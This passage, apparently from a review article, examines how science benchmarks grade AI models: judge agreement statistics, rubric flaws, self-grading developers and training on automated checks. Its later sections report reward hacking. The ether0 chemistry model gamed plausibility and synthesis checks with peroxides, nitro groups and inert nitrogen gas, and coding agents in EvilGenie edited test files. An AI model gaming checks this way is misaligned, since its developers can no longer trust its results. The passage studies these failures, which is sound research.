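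Each model worked through the problems under three conditions, which changed only what it could see. These are the percentages of points earned when the models received the problems' images:

| What the model sees | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem at once | 23.2% | 53.8% |
| One subquestion at a time, with its own earlier answers | 28.8% | 59.4% |
| One subquestion at a time, with the correct answer to the previous one | 30.4% | 64.9% |

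Guo and colleagues give two explanations for the 5.6-point gap between GPT-5.6-Sol's first two results. In the abstract, they attribute it to the burden of handling the whole problem in one pass, but later they attribute it to mistakes that the model carries forward. The first explanation is more plausible, because a model that answers everything at once also builds on its own mistakes. GPT-5.6-Sol gained a further 1.6 points when it received a correct answer to build on, which is a better estimate of how much it lost to carried-over mistakes. Even then, it lost almost 70% of the points, so most of its losses arose within single subquestions or in the marking.

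Other changes to the setup changed the scores much more. GLM-5.2 scored 23.5% on whole problems when it read the benchmark developers' descriptions of the images, and 52.0% when it could consult a separate image-reading model. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 61.5% to 46.2% with the same change. Swings this large make it risky to attribute a gap of a few points to a single cause. Guo and colleagues call the agreement between the judge and human graders "high" but give no figure.

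### Measuring agreement between graders

The rate at which two graders agree can be misleading. Suppose an expert and a judge model each pass 80 of the same 100 answers. They both pass 70 and both fail 10, so they agree on 80%. But a grader that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the expert on 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

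Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders passed answers at random, each at their actual pass rate. With pass rates of 80%, they would both pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. If the expert and the judge had each passed half of the answers, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

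*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used kappa to test GPT-5 as a judge of medical answers. The benchmark has 282 questions that patients and relatives sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline, with 3,130 criteria for grading the answers. Two oncology fellows, doctors training as cancer specialists, independently graded answers to 40 of the questions. The average kappa between GPT-5 and the fellows was 0.528, and the kappa between the two fellows was 0.518, so GPT-5 agreed with the fellows about as well as they agreed with each other.

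That is still a lot of disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also report F1 scores, another measure of agreement. If these scores cover the criteria marked as met, and the fellows marked similar shares of criteria as met, the fellows agreed on only about 80% of the criteria.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in law and finance in *PRBench*. Two of their three candidate judge models agreed with the experts (kappa of about 0.60) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.589). The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 0.535, so developers have to test each judge separately.

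Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *ChemExplain*, with agreement of 0.919 between GPT-5.2 and eight chemists and 0.913 among the chemists. However, they used Gwet's AC₂, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. They chose it because kappa can be very low when nearly all ratings are high, even if the graders rarely disagree. In its simplest form, for pass-or-fail grades, AC₂ takes chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. The two graders with a kappa of 0.375 would score (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.71, on this measure.

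The judge's task was also different. It rated the quality of multiple-choice questions drawn from chemistry papers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and did not mark any model's answers. The chemists' average rating for the accepted questions was 4.53, so the chemists and the judge were mostly choosing between 4 and 5. ChemExplain is therefore evidence that a judge model can help to screen questions, but only weak evidence that the same model could mark a free-form explanation of a reaction.

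### What a pass mark does to small errors

A few mistakes on single criteria can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth one point each and seven points are a pass. An answer truly deserves seven, and the grader has a 10% chance of misjudging each item. The answer passes if the grader wrongly grants at least as many points as it wrongly withholds:

- The grader withholds none of the seven deserved points with probability 0.9⁷, or 0.478, and the answer passes.
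- It withholds exactly one with probability 0.372. The answer then passes only if the grader also wrongly grants one of the other three points, which has probability 0.271. This adds 0.101.
- Larger numbers of errors that cancel out add about 0.003.

The total is 0.583, so an answer that deserves to pass fails about 42% of the time. The same calculation for other answers gives:

| Points truly deserved | Chance of a pass |
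|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 95% |

An error rate of 10% per criterion is realistic, since two graders making independent errors at that rate would disagree on 18% of criteria, close to the roughly 20% implied for the oncology fellows. Even a long rubric can misgrade borderline answers. With 20 one-point items, a pass mark of 14 and the same error rate, an answer that deserves exactly 14 fails about 57% of the time, because a grader can wrongly deny any of the 14 points it earned but wrongly award only the other six.

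Average scores avoid the sudden drop at the pass mark, but random errors distort them too. With the same 10% error rate, an answer that deserves eight points gets 7.4 on average and one that deserves two gets 2.6, so a real gap of six points shrinks to 4.8.

A pass mark can also magnify differences between models. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind was 5.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on average score but 10.4 points ahead on pass rate. Liu and colleagues publish both figures, so readers can see how much of a lead depends on the pass mark. Grading an answer several times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time.

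### Making judge models agree

Judge models agree more when they are given specific criteria. Jeong tested this on the open biomedical questions in OpenBioRQ, which have no reference answers. When judge models scored each answer on broad qualities, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jeong then had a model write a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question and gave every judge the same checklist. The correlation rose to 0.82.

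One question asks whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. An answer should mention a particular protein involved in that system and acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, and it must not present one as proven. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the judge can give full, half or no credit for it. When Jeong replaced the judge with a model from another company, each tested model's share of solved questions changed by at most 4.1 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with scores given by medical experts.

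Half credit is convenient for rubric authors but hard to apply consistently. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three judge models with human graders on long reports about general research questions. The measure was macro F1, which averages over the possible verdicts and is 1 for a perfect match. With three verdicts (satisfied, partly satisfied and not satisfied), the judges scored 0.53 to 0.57. Merging "partly satisfied" with "not satisfied" raised the scores to between 0.72 and 0.76.

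Some of this rise occurs because two options are easier to match by luck than three. If the verdicts were evenly spread, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Yes-or-no criteria still score higher after correcting for this, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Including short examples in a criterion raised agreement by one to four points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts fell by about 20 points, probably because the new wording changed what the criteria meant. Zhao and colleagues found a criterion in their own rubrics that said only that high-dose vitamin C "has not been proven to improve outcomes". One judge model gave an answer no points because the answer didn't say this, and another gave the same answer all ten because it didn't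 recommend vitamin C. The revised criterion requires the answer to state explicitly that the benefit is unproven.

### Agreement is not correctness

High agreement shows that graders apply a rubric in the same way, but the rubric may still be wrong. If a rubric required the old textbook figure of 38 ATP molecules per glucose, every careful grader, human or machine, would reject the newer figure, and kappa would be 1. Comparing graders who share a rubric cannot reveal this kind of benchmark error.

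Judges can also agree closely because a criterion is trivial. They would almost never disagree about whether an answer to the Alzheimer's question names the protein, but an answer could name it and be wrong about everything else. The rise in agreement from 0.35 to 0.82 in Jeong's study shows that the scores became more reproducible, but experts would have to mark the same answers to establish whether the scores also became better measures of quality.

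Judge models may also agree because they share mistakes, and Jeong's citation check did not rule this out. Its two judge models agreed with each other (kappa 0.755) more than either agreed with the human reviewer (kappa 0.29 and 0.51).

A rubric can miss false statements because its criteria usually reward specific statements, and an answer can contain all of those alongside an invented one. In PanCanBench, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check each answer claim by claim on the web, and counted an error only if both models called a claim wrong. Depending on the model tested, 6% to 54% of answers contained at least one error. On 100 answers that people had also checked, the method had a false alarm rate of 5.8% and missed 3.2% of the real errors.

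### Valid alternatives, long answers and one author's view

Critics argue that rubrics penalise answers their writers didn't think of. The phthalocyanine question is a plausible example, since a chemist who proposed another workable synthesis would lose the point. Liu and colleagues' reviewers tried to prevent this by removing requirements that the question didn't state. A stronger test would have several experts answer each question without seeing the rubric, then grade their answers with it. If good experts fail, the rubric is too narrow. FrontierScience has no such baseline, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future work.

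When several answers can be correct, a criterion can also describe what the answer must achieve instead of naming a method. For example, the cloning simulator in BenchBench-Cloning accepts any protocol that produces the right plasmid. This works only if a program or an expert can tell whether an answer meets the goal, which is often impossible for a proposed explanation or a research plan.

Rubrics can also favour long answers that mention everything. A short reply to the PILRA question might be, "No. These mice lack a normal immune system, so the experiment can't show whether blocking PILRA would cause inflammation outside the brain." This reply is correct and identifies a central problem, but it would earn about 19 of the 72 points. In PanCanBench, Claude models scored lowest among the commercial models, mainly because their answers were short.

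Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of the three research assistants they tested, so length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in those scores. They note that longer reports may contain more of the required information. The PILRA question did ask for the main limitations, so a two-sentence reply is incomplete. One remedy is to deduct points for irrelevant or wrong material. PanCanBench takes off five points if an answer claims that scans alone can confirm that a cancer has spread. The PILRA rubric has no deductions, so an answer could add any number of doubtful limitations without losing points.

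A rubric from a single author also reflects that author's opinions about what matters. To reduce this effect, Zhao and colleagues had two fellows write separate rubrics for each question, used a model to merge them, and asked a third fellow to settle the final version. Having a model write the whole rubric is cheaper, but average scores rose by 17.9 points when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Still, 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. Model-written rubrics may therefore be adequate for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model answers patients well. A model also wrote Jeong's checklists, so the same doubt applies to their scores.

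Experts also disagree about the criteria themselves. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. A typical rubric has about 17 criteria, so if the disputed ones are spread randomly across rubrics, about two thirds of the rubrics contain at least one. Developers can drop disputed criteria, as LifeSciBench tends to do by requiring 90% agreement among experts. This makes grading more consistent, but it also removes some of the difficult judgments that open-ended questions are supposed to test.

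### Developers who grade their own models

OpenAI developed both LifeSciBench and FrontierScience, tested its own models on them, and reported an OpenAI model in first place on each. Liu and colleagues ask readers to consider this when interpreting the results. The question writers for FrontierScience worked partly against OpenAI's models, which should have put those models at a disadvantage. But GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own and those of its successors.

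A judge model could favour its own style of writing or accept errors it would make itself. Two of the studies show no clear sign of this. GPT-5.6-Sol, the judge in ChemArgus, scored lowest of the seven models that received images and tried to solve whole problems. GLM-5.1 served as a judge in Jeong's citation check and rejected 57% of its own citations, compared with 13% and 20% for the other two models. Neither result rules out favouritism, since both models might have done even worse with an impartial judge.

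Developers can test for it by having another company's model mark the same answers, as Jeong did, and by having experts mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Independent researchers could run these tests on the 60 public FrontierScience questions, whose rubrics OpenAI has released. For LifeSciBench, OpenAI warns that it may limit the release of tasks and rubrics for reasons such as privacy, licensing and biological safety, so outsiders may have to rely on OpenAI's own checks.

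## What happens when models are trained on the checks?

Developers can use a grader to train a model as well as to test it. Training makes the model better at passing the check, but a pass may then be weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One common version compares each answer with the others in its group:

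A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r is the answer's own reward. Suppose one answer in a group of four passes the check and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the passing answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four pass or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation doesn't depend on why an answer passed, so a trick that satisfies the program has the same effect on training as good chemistry.

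A checker can also help a model without changing it, as UMR's executor did for GPT-6.2 Astra, but without the checker the model would make the same mistakes as before. *ReTRACE* instructs a language model to query retrosynthesis software for every molecule it still has to make, instead of relying on its chemical intuition. The software runs five prediction programs in parallel, and another tool looks up which materials a chemist can buy. *SureRoute* checks routes after a model has proposed them, and *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (2025) combines several reaction scorers to filter out implausible steps.

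A developer can also build a physical law into the system, as in FlowER, which cannot lose an atom regardless of its training. Training on a check only makes violations rarer, but the improvement remains when the check is no longer run.

### The ether0 model

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, applied reinforcement learning to a small general-purpose model from the company Mistral. The result was ether0, which FutureHouse released in June 2025. They trained it on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. These are some of the tasks:

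| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | The atoms match and the molecule looks plausible |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A predictive model estimates the required change, and the molecule looks plausible |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | A chemist can buy every starting material, and a program called Molecular Transformer predicts that they give the target |
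| Predict a reaction's product | The molecule exactly matches the recorded product |
| Choose the molecule with a given property | The choice matches a measurement |

An answer usually earned 1 if it had the right format and passed the check, and 0 otherwise. Narayanan and colleagues first trained seven specialist models on groups of tasks, then trained one model on the specialists' correct answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks. On one task, according to the announcement *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the model got nothing right for 100 training steps, then produced a few correct answers by chance and began to improve.

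ether0 scored higher than every other model tested, and higher than four human contractors, on all the tasks without multiple-choice options. It predicted 70% of reaction products correctly after about 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer got 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and no more than 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset.

The product-prediction result is the most convincing because the reference answers are recorded reactions that ether0 had not seen. On tasks such as proposing a molecule with a given formula, Narayanan and colleagues used the same plausibility check in training and in the final test. That check had already scored ether0's answers many thousands of times during training, but had never been used to train its competitors.

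The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, whose answers come from measurements. ether0 got 50.1% right and OpenAI's older model o1 got 52.2%, although ether0 scored higher when the prompt included one labelled example. The training data contained only about 16,000 of these questions, which may also explain the weaker result.

The synthesis reward has a different weakness. It relied on Molecular Transformer to judge whether ether0's proposals would work, but ether0 became better than Molecular Transformer at predicting reactions. Molecular Transformer was probably more accurate on the synthesis targets, which the researchers built from well-known types of reaction, but its mistakes still affected the reward.

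### How ether0 satisfied its rewards

Reward hacking means satisfying a reward without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model asked for any molecule with the formula C₂H₆O₂ could answer with ethylene glycol (`OCCO`), the main ingredient of antifreeze, or dimethyl peroxide (`COOC`), an explosive. Both have the right atoms and the right number of bonds at each atom, so a program that checks only those things would reward them equally.

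Narayanan and colleagues saw the model insert peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms, and hydrazines, which contain a nitrogen–nitrogen bond, to raise solubility. They tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, and found that the model could exploit all of them in similar ways. Hand-written rules can also be wrong about chemistry. In *Automating Science*, a Latent Space interview, FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White described a loophole involving compounds with six nitrogen atoms in a row. He had thought these impossible, but a paper in *Nature* that year showed that they can exist under extreme conditions.

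The rule that worked best compared each proposed molecule with a collection of molecules that chemists had made. A molecule passed only if all its ring systems, and the surroundings of each of its atoms out to two bonds away, appeared in that collection. The rule is conservative, since it rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring even if a chemist could make it.

The model then began to overuse nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens). These are common in real molecules, so they passed the check, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. Narayanan and colleagues filtered the specialists' answers used to train the combined model, removing those with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and a few other features. They did not use the filter for one task, completing a partial molecule, because it left too few answers. In the last 50 steps of reinforcement learning, they added a bonus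 for correct answers without these features. Peroxides were still on the list, so the comparison with known molecules had not excluded them all.

The synthesis task went through a similar sequence. In one sample prompt, quoted in the blog post *links for july*, the task is to propose a commercially feasible one-step route to `Cc1cccc(CN(C)CC(C)O)c1O`. A chemist might join a simpler aldehyde and amine. White says the model instead added nitrogen gas, which is purchasable but takes no part in the reaction. An early version of the rule presumably gave credit for any purchasable ingredient.

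The model next proposed acid–base reactions that move a single atom. For the target above, it could have started from the compound's own hydrochloride salt and added sodium hydroxide. That reaction works, but the salt is as hard to obtain as the target. White's final rule closes this loophole by requiring every starting material to be in a very large catalogue of purchasable compounds.

Training can change unrewarded parts of an answer in unintended ways. For example, ether0's reasoning began to include invented words and text in other languages. When a judge model removed examples with Arabic characters from the training data, ether0 started using Cyrillic characters instead, so the researchers filtered out more than two dozen character sets.

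### Training on filtered reactions

Developers can also use a check to choose a model's training examples. *SureRoute technical report* (2026) argues that retrosynthesis developers spent a decade training models to match recorded answers, which doesn't test whether a reaction would work on the molecule in question. Zagribelnyy and colleagues tried to correct this with a dataset called CREED. They used software to apply about 3,000 expert-written reaction patterns to purchasable building blocks and other molecules, generating many hypothetical reactions. They then scored each reaction with ChemCensor, their program for comparing reactions with precedents in patents, and discarded those that scored zero.

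After the researchers removed overlaps with the USPTO-50K test, 6,382,667 reactions remained for 653,567 products, or about ten ways to make each. They trained a language model, C3LM, on these reactions. On their 100 new molecules, two versions of C3LM had the highest share of proposals that passed ChemCensor, ahead of Grok 4.1, the best general-purpose model. The best average score over ten answers was 0.86 on ChemCensor's scale from 0 to 5, presumably from one of those two versions.

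Some of this lead arises because ChemCensor both selected the training reactions and scored the results. If ChemCensor wrongly accepts a reaction, C3LM could learn the error from the training data and get credit for it in the test. The new molecules show that C3LM did not merely memorise its examples, but they can't show whether it learned which reactions are chemically sound or only which ones ChemCensor accepts.

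Zagribelnyy and colleagues also trained a version of C3LM with ChemCensor's score as the reward. It came fifth of 15 models on the new molecules, behind the two that had learned from filtered examples. The benchmark counts repeated suggestions as failures, so this version may have ranked lower because the reward led it to repeat a few safe answers. A follow-up, *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis*, expanded the dataset to about 45.6 million reactions and trained the model to propose several different routes at once.

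### Can a model game an exact law?

There is a good case for training on conservation laws. Confident prose doesn't affect a program that counts atoms, and an equation that passes is balanced however the model learned to write it. Judge models and people are easier to sway. White says that training on people's preferences among scientific hypotheses failed because people responded to tone, practicality and specific facts, and paid little attention to how much a hypothesis would matter if true. Training on a rubric with no deductions, like the one for the PILRA question, would teach a model to list every limitation it could think of.

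Simulators fall in between, since their arithmetic is exact but their physical models are approximate. White gives the example of water simulations, some of which researchers set to 330 kelvin, about 57 °C, to make the water behave as it does at room temperature. A model trained on such a simulator could learn its errors along with the physics. *Synthesizability via reward engineering* (Dekleva, Voronov and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem in programs that invent drug-like molecules, where the reward has to favour molecules with a realistic synthetic pathway.

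But an exact law can be a poor reward if it covers only part of what the developer wants. A model rewarded only for balanced equations could write H₂O₂ → H₂O₂ every time. Zagribelnyy and colleagues' benchmark has a separate category of failure for reactions whose starting materials include the product. Requiring the substances to change would exclude H₂O₂ → H₂O₂, but the permanganate equation with one peroxide would still pass.

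Even a check that counts atoms depends on what the program accepts as an answer. Narayanan and colleagues illustrate their formula task with C₃H₁₀O₂, which is probably a slip, because a molecule with three carbons and two oxygens can hold at most eight hydrogens. A program that only counted atoms would still accept `CCCO.O`, which is propanol and a separate water molecule, but ether0's rules do not allow such mixtures, apart from salts.

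Training a model on a check can improve its answers while making a pass weaker evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose that before this training, 30 of every 100 answers are sound, and that all the sound answers pass the check, as do 20% of the unsound ones. Then 44 answers pass, and 68% of those are sound. Suppose that after training, 40 answers are sound, but the model has also learned the check's loopholes, so 90% of the unsound answers pass. Now 94 answers pass, and only 43% of those are sound.

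Training on a check doesn't weaken the evidence that a pass provides if no unsound answer can pass. An exact match with a correctly recorded product comes close to meeting this condition, but conservation of atoms does not, because an incorrect reaction can still balance. A developer can train on mass balance without making the atom count less accurate, but should then stop treating a balanced equation as a sign that the model knows the reaction.

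### Checks kept out of training

Developers usually hold back some questions from training. Testing a model on these questions shows whether it memorised answers, but not whether it learned to exploit loopholes in the check, because a trick that works on the training questions works on new ones too. Detecting such exploits requires a held-out check, one that was not used in training and misses different errors.

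ChemCensor served as a held-out check for ether0. On the new molecules, ether0 ranked ninth of 15 by the share of its proposals that passed, ahead of GPT-5.2 but behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The model in *RetroDFM-R* (2025), whose training also ended with reinforcement learning, came tenth. Both beat several general-purpose models, so their training probably taught them some transferable chemistry. But ether0 did not lead here as it had on its own tests, partly because newer competitors had appeared. The benchmark also required several different answers per molecule, which may put a model trained to give one at a disadvantage.

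Evidence from programming suggests that adding more tests of the same kind helps little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems they could easily cheat on, for example by editing the files that tested their work. A judge model detected the clear cases well, and extra tests that the agents had not seen improved detection only slightly. In chemistry, the equivalent would be to have a chemist or a judge model read a sample of the passing answers. A chemist would immediately notice, for example, an answer that listed nitrogen gas as an ingredient.

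A held-out check stops being held out when developers respond to a failure by adding the check to the reward, as the ether0 team did with nitro groups. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reports that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up this kind of training, so patching individual loopholes may not be enough. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) adds that reward hacking depends on the course of training as well as on badly designed rewards. ether0's sudden progress after 100 steps without a correct answer suggests that a model could also find a loophole by chance and then repeat it.

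Laboratory results are the hardest check to game, but neither project used them as evidence. Narayanan and colleagues used software and existing records to score ether0, and ChemCensor scored C3LM. In a direct test, chemists would try proposals from the model before and after training without knowing which were which. If the trained model's proposals pass the software far more often but work in the laboratory no more often, the model has learned mainly to satisfy the check.
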